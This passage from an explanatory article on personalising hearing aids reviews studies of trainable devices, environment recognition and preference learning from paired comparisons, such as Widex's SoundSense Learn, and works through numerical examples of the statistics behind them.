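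Ten participants changed the prescription enough for a meaningful comparison, and eight of them (80%) preferred their trained setting. Another eight trained very little and had no preference. The remaining eight gave unreliable answers. Training therefore led to a clear preference for the new setting in eight of 26 people, or 31%. The 80% comes from only ten people, and if they had chosen at random, eight or more would have picked the trained setting about 5% of the time. In the diary, the researchers counted a difference of more than 0.2 points on a ten-point satisfaction scale as a preference, which is a low threshold, although they checked it against interviews.

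To see whether people would train their hearing aids the same way twice, Keidser and Alamudi reset the devices and had 19 participants start again. For 12 (63%), the trained changes in the two rounds were significantly correlated. According to Walravens, the first round explained 29% to 81% of the variation in the second for these 12. Of the other seven, four trained something different and three hardly moved from the prescription the second time. Participants made fewer adjustments in the second round, perhaps because they were tired of the study or the novelty had worn off, so the 63% may understate how repeatable training can be.

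Two of the 26 participants trained their hearing aids to settings they liked less than the prescription. This shouldn't happen if people turn the control only towards what they prefer. These two had been encouraged to try many settings, and may not have heard the differences well enough to return to the ones they preferred.

New users might also train away gain they need. In a trial of 36 new users reported by Palmer (2012), all but "a couple" ended with a setting that suited their hearing loss. In their diaries, 22 of the 36 (61%) preferred the trained setting to the prescription. Walravens notes that the trial itself was unpublished, so it is hard to tell how strong those preferences were.

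### How people actually train

In the trials by Zakis and by Keidser and Alamudi, participants knew that they were supposed to experiment. Walravens wanted to know what people do without that pressure. Twenty-three older adults, 20 of whom had used hearing aids before, received trainable devices and a remote control with buttons for volume and "sharpness", which changed the high-frequency gain. Walravens told them that the devices would try to learn from their changes, but that they didn't have to adjust the sound unless they wanted to.

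Two participants made no changes in the first two weeks, were satisfied and left the study as planned. Three others dropped out. The remaining 18 made a median of 21 adjustments a week in the first two weeks and about nine a week in the following four. By the end, 11 of the 18 had moved at least one setting far enough to count as trained, which usually meant 2 dB. In the earlier trial with encouragement, 24 of 26 met a similar criterion. Probably fewer people train a device in ordinary use, therefore, than the published trials suggest.

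Most of the trained changes were also small. After six weeks, 89% of the measured settings were still within 2 dB of the prescription. High-frequency gain changed most, with 28% of settings at least 2 dB away, twice as many as after two weeks, so some people clearly needed more than two weeks of training. Low-frequency gain barely changed, partly because most participants had open eartips, which leave the hearing aid little control over low frequencies.

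People who had trained their devices rated their hearing in the situations that mattered to them at 4.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.2 for people who had not. This is weak evidence against training, because participants chose whether to train, so those who did may have been the ones who needed it, and many of the changes were too small to hear in a single band. Walravens could not predict who would train based on their hearing, personality, results on a test of mental flexibility and control, or how consistently they had chosen between settings in the laboratory.

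The interviews give a better idea of what went wrong. Some participants forgot the remote control or disliked carrying it. One was embarrassed to use it in company. Several couldn't hear any difference when they changed the sharpness, which is unsurprising because most people notice a high-frequency change only when it is large. One participant left the settings alone "in case I couldn't put it back again".

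Some participants adjusted their hearing aids before or after the sound they had in mind. One turned the volume up before meeting a group, so that nobody would see the remote control. Another adjusted the sound in a quiet room after hearing the floorboards creak. Both adjustments were sensible, but the hearing aid linked them to the sound at the moment the user pressed the button. If the first user did this regularly, her device would learn to be louder in quiet places and would still be too soft for the group. Walravens found trained settings in the quiet class for several people and thinks early or late adjustments explain them. A device could reduce this error by also analyzing the sound in the minutes after a change, or by asking the user what the change was for.

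Clinicians had mixed views of training. In 2015, Walravens and colleagues surveyed 259 Australian clinicians, of whom 137 activated training for at least some clients, 87 had made no active decision about it and 35 had switched it off. Only 5 to 11% of the professional organisations' members responded, so the survey probably overstates how much clinicians used the feature. Other clinicians had told researchers that clients might undo careful programming, or wonder what they were paying the clinician for. Of 81 hearing aid users, 15 said they had trained a device, and 14 of those would do it again.

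By 2019, some manufacturers still offered trainable hearing aids in their middle and upper ranges, but training had started to move to phone apps. In 2018, Widex introduced an app in which users compared pairs of settings. The app saved the result as a separate programme and left the default setting unchanged. This keeps the device from drifting without users noticing, but they have to remember to select the programme each time.

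### Two cafés that sound the same

A sound classifier groups recordings by features such as level, signal-to-noise ratio and how the sound varies over time. Most hearing aids use a fixed list of classes, which manufacturers choose without knowing where a particular user spends her day. A better classifier could distinguish the woman's café from the restaurant where she meets her sister, if the two sound different.

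A hearing aid that relates adjustments only to the surrounding sound can't distinguish between two visits to the same café. On Saturday, a user is there with her friend and wants to follow every word. On Tuesday, she is alone with a book and wants the voices around her to fade. The sound level, signal-to-noise ratio and background babble may be identical, but her listening intention, meaning what she is trying to hear or ignore, is different. If she turns the gain up on Saturday and down on Tuesday, the algorithm will treat her adjustments as inconsistent, although she has two clear preferences.

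A phone can supply some of the missing information. One system that Walravens describes changes the hearing aid's directional microphones when the phone detects that the user is walking. A device could also check whether the user is speaking, since people rarely speak while reading. But someone at a lecture is also silent and wants to hear every word, so at some point the user has to say what she is doing.

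Ecological momentary assessment (EMA) can collect such reports on the spot. *Learning Hearing Aid Preferences from Key Complex Listening Situations in Everyday Life* (Pontoppidan, Sørensen and colleagues, 2023) combined EMA with continuous records from the hearing aids of 29 experienced users over four to six weeks. The researchers worked at Eriksholm, a Danish research centre owned by the manufacturer Oticon.

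Each participant could switch between four programmes: the default, one with an extra 4 to 6 dB of gain above 1,875 Hz, one that applied noise reduction in easier surroundings as well as difficult ones, and one that combined these two changes. The phone recorded the sound level, SNR, programme and volume, and prompted the user for a rating every two hours during the working day. At the end, participants chose one programme for their own hearing aids.

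| Programme chosen | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Default | 38% |
| More high-frequency gain | 17% |
| More noise reduction | 17% |
| Both | 28% |

So 62% preferred something other than the default, but random choices among four programmes would lead to a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. Participants also chose after the researchers had shown them an analysis of their own data, which may have influenced some of them. Individual users could still have had strong preferences, but the totals don't show that they did.

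Pontoppidan and colleagues found no link between the EMA ratings and the programme people chose in the end. The ratings mainly reflected how difficult the situation was. Someone who uses programme A at home and programme B in cafés will give A higher ratings even if B is better in both places. Researchers therefore have to compare programmes within the same kind of situation, which leaves few ratings for each comparison. Four prompts a day for four weeks make a total of 112. If one in 20 arrives when the user is in a noisy café, she can give only five or six ratings there, spread over four programmes.

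People who chose more noise reduction had spent their time in the loudest places, with the most background noise. Those who chose more high-frequency gain had been in quieter places, and those who chose both had been in more varied ones. This pattern makes sense, but two of the groups had only five people each. It also doesn't show whether a given person would want different programmes in different places or one programme suited to their usual mix of places.

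A change in high-frequency gain alters the sound almost everywhere, but a change in when noise reduction starts can be heard only in situations that fall between the old and new thresholds. An earlier study that Pontoppidan and colleagues cite found that users considered a choice of high-frequency gain more useful than a choice of noise reduction, except in noisy places. A user who tries noise reduction settings in her kitchen may correctly report that they all sound the same.

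### When a prediction is better than a guess

With enough reports, a model could learn to predict the user's preferred programme from the sound and what she says she is doing. High accuracy can be misleading. Researchers usually measure accuracy by cross-validation, in which they train the model on part of the data and count its correct predictions on the rest.

If researchers hold back reports at random to test the model, it will have been trained on other reports by the same people. Suppose each user picks the same favourite programme in 90% of her reports, wherever she is. A model that memorises each user's favourite will then be right 90% of the time without using any information about the situation. It may do no better than a guess for a new user, because it has no earlier reports from her.

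Researchers can test for this by holding back all of one person's reports at a time. They also need to compare the model's accuracy with that of a simple guess suited to its users. In the Eriksholm trial, predicting the default for everyone would have been correct for 38% of participants, so a model for new users would have to beat that. A model for existing users would have to beat guessing each person's own most frequent choice, which is usually much harder. An accuracy of more than 90% could be impressive for new users but no better than the simple guess for existing ones.

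### Recognising a place the device has heard before

A hearing aid also needs to recognise environments that its manufacturer did not list. In *A Switching Mechanism for Selecting Environment-Adaptive Personalized Gains in Hearing Aids*, Tasnim and Kehtarnavaz (2026) propose a system that builds its own list of environments as the user encounters them and stores a separate set of gains for each.

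The system first removes the main talker's voice from the recording, because a friend's voice sounds much the same in a café as in a car and would make the two places harder to tell apart. Café babble has to stay in, since it is part of the environment. The speech detector therefore treats a voice as background unless it matches the one that has dominated in the last few minutes.

An audio model then turns each second of the remaining background into a list of 512 numbers, so that similar sounds have similar lists. A second algorithm estimates the probability that the background has changed and starts a new segment when that probability exceeds 95%.

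The system averages the numbers for the finished segment and measures how far they are from each environment in its memory. If the nearest one is within a certain threshold, the user has returned to a known place. Otherwise the system stores a new environment. It learns the threshold ρ from the user's own recordings:

ρ = ½ × (median W + median B)

W is the distance between the two halves of one segment, which should be small because both halves come from the same place. B is the distance between one segment and the one before it, which should be larger. If the median of W were 0.010 and the median of B were 0.030, the threshold would be 0.020, halfway between them.

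When the system recognises a place, it switches to the gains stored for that place. In a new place, it keeps the prescription until the user has completed a series of paired comparisons there, then saves the resulting gains. The woman therefore gets a safe setting on her first visit to a café, and the system never replaces it with a guess based on one or two adjustments, but she gets no benefit until she has done the comparisons.

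Tasnim and Kehtarnavaz tested the switching on recordings of a cocktail party, traffic, the inside of a vehicle and wind, with a talker speaking for about 30% of the time. When they simulated a return to a place by playing another part of the same recording, the system chose correctly after all 105 changes of environment, with a median delay of 17.5 seconds. Much of the delay is deliberate, because the system waits for ten seconds of background sound before choosing.

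The system had more difficulty when the user returned to a different recording of the same kind of place. Its first choice of profile was right after 87% of changes, and it reached the right profile before the end of the visit after 97%. But in 16 of 60 returns it also created an extra profile. This happened because different recordings were closer to the threshold of about 0.020. Among recordings without speech, a return to the same recording was typically 0.008 from the stored environment, and a return to a different one was typically 0.015. Each extra profile would require the user to make another round of comparisons in a similar place, such as a second café.

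When the places were less distinct (a bus, a park, a shopping centre and a street) and the recordings differed, the system reached the stored profile after only 77% of changes. No hearing aid users took part in these tests. The "profiles" were labels used in place of gains, so the tests measured how well the system recognises places but not whether anyone would like the sound.

The system also can't tell the woman's Saturday visit to the café from her Tuesday visit, so both lead to the same profile. Her friend's voice is the best clue in the recording that she is having a conversation, but the system removes it before identifying the place, which is reasonable for recognising a café. The designers did not test using the speech detector's output as a second input, which could give the café one profile for when someone is talking to her and another for when nobody is.

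### What a missing adjustment means

All of these methods need a way to handle the long periods when the user changes nothing. Some training algorithms record the setting only when the user adjusts it, while others record it at regular intervals, and the results can differ greatly. Suppose the woman spends an hour in the café, leaves the volume alone for 55 minutes and then turns it down by 4 dB. An algorithm that averages her adjustments learns −4 dB. One that averages the setting over every minute learns −0.3 dB, because it treats the 55 minutes before her adjustment as evidence that she preferred the prescribed volume.

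She may have been happy for those 55 minutes, or too absorbed in the conversation to think about her hearing aids, or she may have put up with the noise until it became unbearable. Keidser and Alamudi found that the eight participants who trained least were less satisfied with the hearing aids overall than the others, which is a reason not to assume that she was happy.

Three of Walravens's participants had changed nothing, so their adjustment records alone would not have shown whether they could hear well. Two of them, who left after two weeks, could hear well most of the time in every situation they had listed. The third could not hear well enough in at least one situation, and began to use the remote control after a reminder that it might help.

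A decline in adjustments is just as ambiguous, because the user may have adapted or the device may have moved closer to the user's preference. One participant in the same trial used the remote control less in the second week and couldn't say whether "I've got used to it or I've found the settings". The group also wore their hearing aids for about eight hours a day in the later weeks instead of ten, which left less time for adjustments.

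Even a long run of visits without an adjustment doesn't show that a user is satisfied. Suppose half of all users are satisfied and adjust the sound on only 5% of visits to a café, 30% are dissatisfied and adjust it on 30% of visits, and 20% are dissatisfied but have given up and never adjust it. The chance of ten visits in a row without an adjustment is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% for a satisfied user, 0.70¹⁰ ≈ 3% for a dissatisfied user who still tries, and 100% for one who has given up. After weighting by group size, about 59% of the users who made no adjustment in ten visits are satisfied, 2% are dissatisfied but still trying, and 39% have given up.

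| User | Share at the start | Share after ten visits without an adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 50% | 59% |
| Dissatisfied, still adjusting | 30% | 2% |
| Dissatisfied, has given up | 20% | 39% |

The starting percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Silence rules out the users who would have complained but not those who have stopped complaining, so the share of users who have stopped nearly doubles. That share would keep growing with more silent visits, because even satisfied users occasionally touch the control.

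Other records can help distinguish the last group from the first. A user who has given up may wear the hearing aids less, or take them out when she enters the café. A direct question is more informative. Walravens recommends that clinicians review a user's progress two weeks after the fitting, and in the trial a short questionnaire about specific situations was enough to identify the participant who needed help. If the woman visits the café several times without making an adjustment, her phone could ask how much of the conversation she could hear.

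## How does an algorithm find a preference by asking for comparisons?

The woman can also compare settings on her phone. She listens to her friend's voice through two settings, A and B, and taps the one she prefers. But she will put up with a couple of dozen comparisons at most, and a hearing aid has far more settings than that. The algorithm therefore has to choose informative comparisons and use each answer to learn about many settings at once.

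### From choices to hidden values

Suppose that each setting has a value to the user, a number that nobody can observe. The further apart two values are, the more often she picks the better setting. The psychologist Louis Thurstone put this idea into mathematical form in 1927. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a version that is easier to calculate:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

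If the two values are equal, the chance is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The formula also works backwards, so if the woman picks B seven times in ten, B's value to her is about 0.85 higher than A's.

Only the differences between values matter, so adding 10 to every value would not change the model's predictions. The model can also predict choices between settings the user has never compared. If A's value is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, she should choose A over C 88% of the time.

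Thurstone's version explains where the inconsistency comes from. Each time the user hears a setting, her impression of it is its true value plus a random error, and she picks whichever impression is better:

chance of choosing A = Φ((value of A − value of B) / (√2 × σ))

Here σ is the typical size of the error, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The √2 appears because both impressions contain an error. With σ = 1, a difference of 1 gives a 76% chance, close to the Bradley–Terry figure. If a noisy café doubles σ, the same difference gives only 64%. An algorithm can't tell from the choices alone whether a preference is weak or is strong but obscured by noise, because both can produce the same mixture of answers.

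### Learning about settings the user hasn't heard

An algorithm that had only a choice formula would have to test every setting. But settings that differ by a few decibels sound much alike, so the user probably values them about equally. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses this assumption to estimate the value of every setting, including those the user hasn't heard, and how uncertain each estimate is.

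The model needs a rule for how similar the values of two settings are likely to be. A common choice is

similarity = e^−(d² / 2λ²)

where d is the distance between the settings in decibels and λ controls how quickly the similarity fades. With λ = 4 dB, settings 4 dB apart have a similarity of 0.61. At 8 dB it is 0.14, and at 12 dB only 0.01. If λ is too large, the model smooths over a narrow peak in the user's preference. If it is too small, each answer applies to hardly any other setting. The algorithm can estimate λ from the user's answers, and it can use a different λ for each frequency band.

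Nielsen developed this approach for hearing aids in *Systems for Personalization of Hearing Instruments* (2015), a PhD thesis at the Technical University of Denmark carried out jointly with the manufacturer Widex. Some earlier researchers had tried search procedures that needed an unrealistic number of answers even for a few settings, and others had assumed the shape of the user's preference in advance. *Predicting preference judgments* had already used Gaussian processes to predict which of two distorted sounds a listener would prefer, and its predictions for people with hearing loss improved significantly when the model learned from each person separately. Nielsen's system also used its model to decide what to ask next.

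### Four questions about bass

Suppose the algorithm adjusts only the low-frequency gain for the woman in the café, and considers changes of −8, −4, 0, +4 and +8 dB from her prescription. She moves a slider to show how much better one setting is, instead of just tapping A or B. To keep the arithmetic simple, the algorithm treats her answer as a measurement of the difference in value, with a typical error of 0.5 (a variance of 0.25). All the estimates start at 0 with a variance of 1, and λ is 4 dB.

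The first pair is random, −4 and +8 dB. She prefers +8 by 1 point. The estimate for each setting x then changes by

(similarity of x to the winner − similarity of x to the loser) / (V + 0.25) × (her answer − the predicted answer)

V is the variance of the difference between the two settings, which is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.01 = 1.98. The predicted answer was 0, so the estimate for +4 dB, which she hasn't heard, rises by (0.61 − 0.14) / 2.23 × 1 = 0.21. The estimate for the prescription, which is closer to the setting that lost the comparison, falls by the same amount.

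To choose the next question, the algorithm takes the current favourite, +8 dB, and looks for the most promising challenger. The usual measure is expected improvement:

expected improvement = m × Φ(m/s) + s × φ(m/s)

Here m is the challenger's estimated value minus the favourite's, s is the uncertainty about that difference, and φ is the height of the normal curve. A challenger scores well if it is probably better than the favourite, or if it is probably worse but its value is very uncertain. For +4 dB, m is −0.23 and s is 0.82, which gives an expected improvement of 0.22. The prescription and −8 dB both score 0.12, and −4 dB scores 0.01, so the next question is about +4 dB.

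After each answer the algorithm also updates the uncertainties and similarities, then repeats the calculation.

| Question | Her answer | −8 dB | −4 dB | 0 dB | +4 dB | +8 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. −4 or +8 | +8 by 1.0 | −0.27 | −0.44 | −0.21 | +0.21 | +0.44 |
| 2. +8 or +4 | +4 by 0.5 | −0.38 | −0.53 | +0.08 | +0.61 | +0.31 |
| 3. +4 or −8 | +4 by 1.5 | −0.62 | −0.50 | +0.26 | +0.78 | +0.41 |
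| 4. +4 or 0 | +4 by 0.5 | −0.62 | −0.50 | +0.27 | +0.78 | +0.41 |

The third question tests −8 dB because that setting has the highest expected improvement, 0.09. The algorithm predicts that −8 dB will be about 1 point worse than +4 dB, but there is no direct evidence about −8 dB, and the uncertainty is also about 1 point. The woman will hear a very thin version of her friend's voice and may wonder why the app is playing it.

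The fourth answer hardly changes the estimates, because the algorithm had predicted 0.52 and she answered 0.5, but it reduces the uncertainty about the difference between +4 dB and the prescription from 0.60 to 0.38. The best remaining question has an expected improvement of only 0.04, compared with 0.22 after the first answer, so the algorithm could reasonably stop at +4 dB.

Real systems have to handle several bands at once and treat the answers more carefully. Nielsen points out that errors on a slider with fixed ends don't follow a normal distribution, and the thesis develops other error models for them. With plain A or B answers, the update has no exact formula, so the computer has to approximate it. A slider answer contains more information than an A or B answer, and in a simulated example in the thesis, the model needed fewer slider answers.

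Nielsen also tested the system with hearing aid users. With up to four settings to adjust, it needed 10 to 20 comparisons to find a combination that individual users significantly preferred. In a smaller experiment, five users adjusted two settings that control how the hearing aid handles speech in noise. The differences were extremely subtle, but for four of the five users, a second run gave roughly the same result as the first.

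### SoundSense Learn

Widex turned Nielsen's system into SoundSense Learn, the comparison feature it introduced in its phone app in 2018. Balling, Mølgaard and colleagues, who all worked for Widex or its parent company, describe how it works in *The Collaboration between Hearing Aid Users and Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Sound* (2021).

The user first selects what she is doing, such as dining, and what she wants, such as conversation or less noise. She then compares pairs of settings with a slider, and the algorithm uses expected improvement to select each new pair. It adjusts the gain in three overlapping bands:

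| Band | Frequencies | Range of adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Bass | 100 to 700 Hz | −12 to +12 dB |
| Middle | 600 to 3,600 Hz | −12 to +6 dB |
| Treble | 2,200 to 10,000 Hz | −12 to +6 dB |

The smaller increases in the upper two bands reduce the risk of feedback. Each of the three bands has 13 steps, which makes 13³ = 2,197 settings and about 2.4 million possible pairs. Users of SoundSense Learn compare at most 24 pairs, or about 0.001% of the total.

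That percentage makes the task look harder than it is. If the steps were large enough for a typical listener to have a preference, there would be around five levels of bass, three of middle and three of treble, or 45 settings and 990 pairs. Finding a good setting in 24 questions is still useful, but much less surprising.

The first version stopped after 20 comparisons. Widex then used anonymous data from its users to work out how quickly the expected improvement usually shrinks, and later versions can stop once the expected improvement is small. The user can also stop whenever she likes the sound, and can save the result as a programme.

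The app can find the best setting only within its three bands. It does not adjust compression speed, noise reduction or the directional microphone, although one of these may be the real problem in a noisy café.

### What Widex's tests found

In an early test with music, eight of ten participants reached settings that they significantly preferred to the original ones in a blind comparison. For the other two, the algorithm never converged on a setting. Balling and colleagues take this to mean that those two had no systematic preference.

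*Perceptual Effects of Adjusting Hearing-Aid Gain by Means of a Machine-Learning Approach* (Jensen, Hau and colleagues, 2019) reports a more thorough trial with 20 experienced hearing aid users, whose average age was 72. Three of the five researchers worked for Widex, and the other two for SenseLab, the Danish laboratory where the trial took place.

The hearing aids sat on a dummy head in a room with 22 loudspeakers, and participants listened over headphones next door. They used the app in 12 recorded scenes, making 20 comparisons in each. Their goal was better music quality in four scenes, more comfortable background sound in another four, and clearer speech in the last four. On a second visit they rated recordings of their own settings and of the hearing aid's automatic setting from 0 to 100, without knowing which was which.

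| What participants tried to improve | Automatic setting | Their own setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sound quality, four pieces of music | 60.0 | 66.5 |
| Comfort, all four scenes | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| Comfort, traffic noise only | 43.8 | 54.1 |
| Clarity, four scenes with speech | 48.6 | 49.5 |

Only the improvements for music and traffic noise were statistically significant. The other three comfort scenes contained background conversation, and some participants said they felt it was impolite to listen in. They may have switched between judging comfort and trying to follow or ignore the words. The result for clarity is less surprising, since the automatic setting was already designed to make speech intelligible and three broad gain controls can't remove noise.

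Individual results varied widely around the averages. Two participants rated their own settings for both music and comfort much lower than the automatic one. In *Effects of personalizing hearing-aid parameter settings using a real-time machine-learning approach*, Jensen, Balling and Nielsen (2019) think the most likely reason for such results is that these participants changed their criteria from one comparison to the next. The adjustments gave almost no clue to who had benefited.

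Participants added about 5 dB of bass on average. They might have wanted less if they had worn the hearing aids, because extra bass can make a user's own voice sound boomy, and they never heard their own voices through the dummy head. Many choices also ended at the limit of a band, so the best setting for some people may have been outside the available range. Nobody had fine-tuned the automatic setting to the participants' taste, so the trial doesn't show how much the app would help after a good fine-tuning visit.

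Evidence from daily life comes mainly from users' reports and the settings they save. In a survey of 118 people in nine countries, which Widex published in Hearing Review (2019), 53 had used SoundSense Learn during a seven-week trial of new hearing aids. Of these, 38 said it had improved at least one situation and 42 would recommend it. The survey had no comparison group, and the people who chose to use the feature were probably those most likely to benefit from it. Among all owners who had access, only about one in five used it. Widex says the automatic settings were good enough for the others, but some may have found the comparisons too much trouble.

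Users who saved programmes often went back to them. Widex looked at about 13,000 users who had created 33,000 programmes, and more than half of the programmes had been used at least five times. In a later sample, the most common activity was watching television, which is popular but also makes it easy to compare settings, since nobody is waiting for the user to reply.

### Borrowing from other users

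The saved settings in Widex's data were scattered across the whole range, which suggests no single change to the prescription would have satisfied everyone. But Balling and colleagues found clear patterns when they analysed the comparisons instead of the final settings. For each activity, they fitted a Gaussian process to 32,000 comparisons from many users, drew 10,000 possible preference curves from it and grouped the best settings on those curves.

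For transport, all 10,000 fell into one group, with every band turned down but the bass turned down least. For parties, 68% had less bass and treble and about the same midrange, while 23% had every band turned down. For television, the four largest groups covered only 74%. Widex now uses these groups to offer a quicker option, which suggests two settings for the user's activity and lets her pick one.

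The groups probably exaggerate how much people agree. A standard Gaussian process fits one shared preference curve to all the answers. With 32,000 answers, it can estimate the average curve very precisely even if individual users want quite different things. A single group for transport may therefore mean that Widex knows what the average user wants on a train, not that nearly everyone wants the same thing. The suggestions are still a reasonable place to start, as long as the user can reject both.

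One study that Tasnim and colleagues review used other people's answers while allowing more for individual differences. Its model learned how preferences vary across a group and used this as the starting assumption for a new person. It predicted that person's choices better than the two models the researchers compared it with.

### Fewer questions, stronger assumptions

Every method that asks only a few questions must make assumptions about the preferences it hasn't tested. SoundSense Learn assumes that similar settings have similar values. Other designs assume more and can fail in different ways.

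*Efficient Personalization of Amplification in Hearing Aids via Multiband Bayesian Machine Learning* (Ni, Lobarinas and Kehtarnavaz, 2024) assumes that the best gain in one band doesn't depend on the gain in the others. The system has five bands with eight levels each, or 8⁵ = 32,768 settings. Comparing every pair of settings would take over 500 million questions. But the eight levels in one band make only 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, and the system learns about all five bands from the same 28 answers. An earlier method by the same group allowed only three levels per band and still took about 200 comparisons and an hour.

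The assumption is doubtful for a complaint like "tinny", which concerns the balance between bands. Suppose the woman wants the treble 6 dB lower relative to the bass. If the algorithm tests each band alone, she prefers the bass raised by 6 dB and the treble lowered by 6 dB. Applying both adjustments shifts the balance by 12 dB, twice as much as she wanted, and her friend now sounds muffled.

Ni and colleagues checked the assumption with simulated listeners. Each listener had an ideal gain curve and always preferred the setting closer to it in shape, according to a fixed formula. Treating the bands separately recovered the ideal curve every time. This shows that the method works for listeners who follow that formula, but it doesn't show that people follow it.

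The researchers then tried the system with eight people with mild to moderate hearing loss, who compared short sentences in background babble. The session took less than ten minutes. All eight preferred their personal setting to the standard prescription, choosing it six times as often on average, and their word recognition was no worse. The experiment didn't compare the shortcut with a method that learns the bands together, so it doesn't show how much better that method's settings might be.

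In *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison* (Ignatenko, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2021), four researchers at the manufacturer GN instead assume a shape for the preference. The user has one ideal setting, and the value of other settings falls steadily with their distance from it. For one band, this is

value of x = −√w × |x − ideal|

where w describes how sensitive the user is to changes in that band. The algorithm has to learn only two numbers per band, the ideal and the sensitivity, so three bands require six. This is very efficient if the user has a single ideal. It works badly if she likes two different kinds of sound. Widex's data for quiet places show two such patterns, one with everything turned down and another with extra bass and treble, perhaps to hear more of the surroundings. If one user wants both at different times, the algorithm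 will learn one of them or settle somewhere between.

Ignatenko and colleagues also choose questions differently. Their algorithm selects the pair whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the user's future answers. An answer can be hard to predict without reducing that uncertainty. Suppose the woman's ideal is already known to be +4 dB. Her choice between 0 and +8 dB is unpredictable because both are equally far from the ideal, but it would provide no new information. Now suppose the ideal is equally likely to be −4 or +4 dB. Her choice between those two is just as unpredictable, but if she picks the better setting 90% of the time, one answer raises the probability that the setting she picked is her ideal from 50% to 90%.

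The method was tested only with simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. Such tests can reveal that an algorithm is slow or gets stuck even under ideal conditions, but they can't show whether real people's preferences have a single peak or whether boredom would affect their answers.

The simplest search is among a small number of ready-made settings. Tasnim and colleagues describe a system for over-the-counter hearing aids that replaces a space of 24 dimensions with a set of presets, designed to suit a large share of people with mild to moderate hearing loss. An algorithm known as a duelling bandit finds the user's favourite. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler has to decide which machine to try next.)

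A knockout tournament among 16 presets needs only 15 comparisons. But if the user picks the best preset in 80% of its comparisons, that preset will survive all four rounds only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. A bandit algorithm keeps asking about the presets that could still be the best and stops asking about those that have lost too often, so one bad answer doesn't eliminate a preset. It doesn't have to assume anything about the shape of the preference, but it can't give the user a sound that isn't among the presets.

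### Learning from "like" and "dislike"

A hearing-aid user in the middle of a conversation may not want to make even ten comparisons. *A Probabilistic Modeling Approach to Hearing Loss Compensation* (van de Laar and de Vries, 2016) proposes a system that switches to another setting only when users signal that they are dissatisfied. If they signal approval, the system stores a few seconds of the incoming sound, together with the gain it applied, as an example of what they like.

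The system picks each new setting by Thompson sampling, choosing at random according to how probable it is that the user prefers each one. If the algorithm gives +4 dB a 60% probability, +8 dB 30% and 0 dB 10%, it proposes each setting that often. It therefore usually tries the setting that looks best but sometimes checks an alternative. As the user approves more proposals, the probabilities concentrate on fewer settings and the system tries alternatives less often. Van de Laar and de Vries worked out the mathematics and ran simulations, but didn't test the system with users.

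*A Probabilistic Generative Model for Spectral Speech Enhancement* (Hidalgo-Araya, Trésor and colleagues, March 2026) describes a successor, AIDA-2, designed to take "like" and "dislike" signals while the hearing aid is running. One part of the model recognises the surroundings and another tracks the user's reactions. Together they are meant to control how the hearing aid separates speech from noise. So far, the researchers have tested only the speech processing, on a standard set of recordings. They leave learning from users' reactions to later work, so there is no evidence yet that it helps anyone.

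These signals take less effort than a comparison but are harder to interpret. If the woman presses "dislike" as a waiter drops a tray, the hearing aid will change its setting, the noise will stop by itself, and she may press "like", which the algorithm will credit to the new setting. In a comparison, she hears both settings within a few seconds of each other, so the surroundings are less likely to determine her answer. A "dislike" also doesn't show which other setting she would prefer. And if she presses nothing, she may be content or may have given up, which is the same ambiguity that arises with a trainable hearing aid.

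### Would users rather compare or adjust?

*User Experience in Training a Personalized Hearing System* (Aldaz, Haydell and colleagues, 2014) describes a study in which sixteen hearing aid users, with an average age of 55.5, used a phone app called Awear for six weeks. They could try two screens in the app. On the A/B test screen, they listened to two unnamed settings and answered "A is better", "B is better" or "No difference". On the other, they used labelled buttons to switch the directional microphone and noise reduction on or off. The Oticon Foundation paid for the study.

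Ten participants preferred the A/B test, three preferred the buttons and three had no preference. Seven of the ten said the A/B test was simpler or more intuitive. The three who preferred the buttons were the only ones who already actively used the programmes and volume control on their own hearing aids. The researchers then showed both screens to 24 more people. Of all 40 people, 23 preferred the A/B test, 10 preferred the buttons and 7 had no preference.

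Participants completed 3,754 evaluations without reminders, or 5.5 a day each, although five others had dropped out in the first few days. The two switchable features gave only four settings, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer comparisons to a wheel or slider for adjusting gain. Aldaz and colleagues also asked people which method they liked, not which gave them better sound.

One participant, aged 76, said that programme A was best for understanding speech and programme B for music, but the app assigned the settings to A and B at random each time. If he acted on this belief by choosing A whenever someone was talking, the algorithm would have received random noise, even though he thought he was expressing a preference.

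### How comparisons go wrong

The most basic problem is that the user may not be able to tell the two settings apart. This becomes more likely as the search succeeds, because the algorithm tends to compare the current favourite with similar settings. SoundSense Learn's steps of 1 or 2 dB are smaller than the changes most listeners in *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech* could hear in a single band. If the phone repeats such a pair, the user will choose each setting about half the time, or leave the slider near the middle. The algorithm can avoid these questions by setting a minimum distance between the two settings. If the user prefers the favourite to every setting outside that distance, the search is finished.

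A user who has no preference but has to answer may fall back on a habit, such as always choosing the second sound. The phone can detect this by swapping the order of the sounds. SoundSense Learn lets the user show that she has no preference by leaving the slider in the middle, and the systems by Aldaz and Ni have a button for "no difference" or "same". The algorithm also has to interpret that answer correctly. In the model by Ignatenko and colleagues, a tie counts as a win for the new setting, so an indifferent user who reported ties honestly would keep moving the algorithm away from settings that were just as good.

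Fatigue makes later answers less reliable than earlier ones. Nielsen found signs that users tired when they repeated the procedure, but also that they got better at the task. In the trial by Jensen, Hau and colleagues, participants made 240 comparisons in a visit of about two hours, so fatigue may explain some of the poor results. An app can check for fatigue by repeating one of the first questions near the end. If the user had a clear preference the first time but now seems to choose at random, or if she has started answering before she could have heard both sounds, the app should stop and keep the estimate from before the decline.

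If the woman's preference changes during the session, perhaps because she tires of a bright sound and starts to choose a duller one, her early answers may be consistent with each other, and so may her late ones, but the two sets contradict each other. An ordinary Gaussian process treats the contradiction as random error. It rates the two sounds about equally and becomes less certain about both, although she had a clear preference each time. An algorithm can detect the change by fitting the first and second halves of the session separately. It could then give recent answers more weight, or ask her whether she is judging clarity or comfort.

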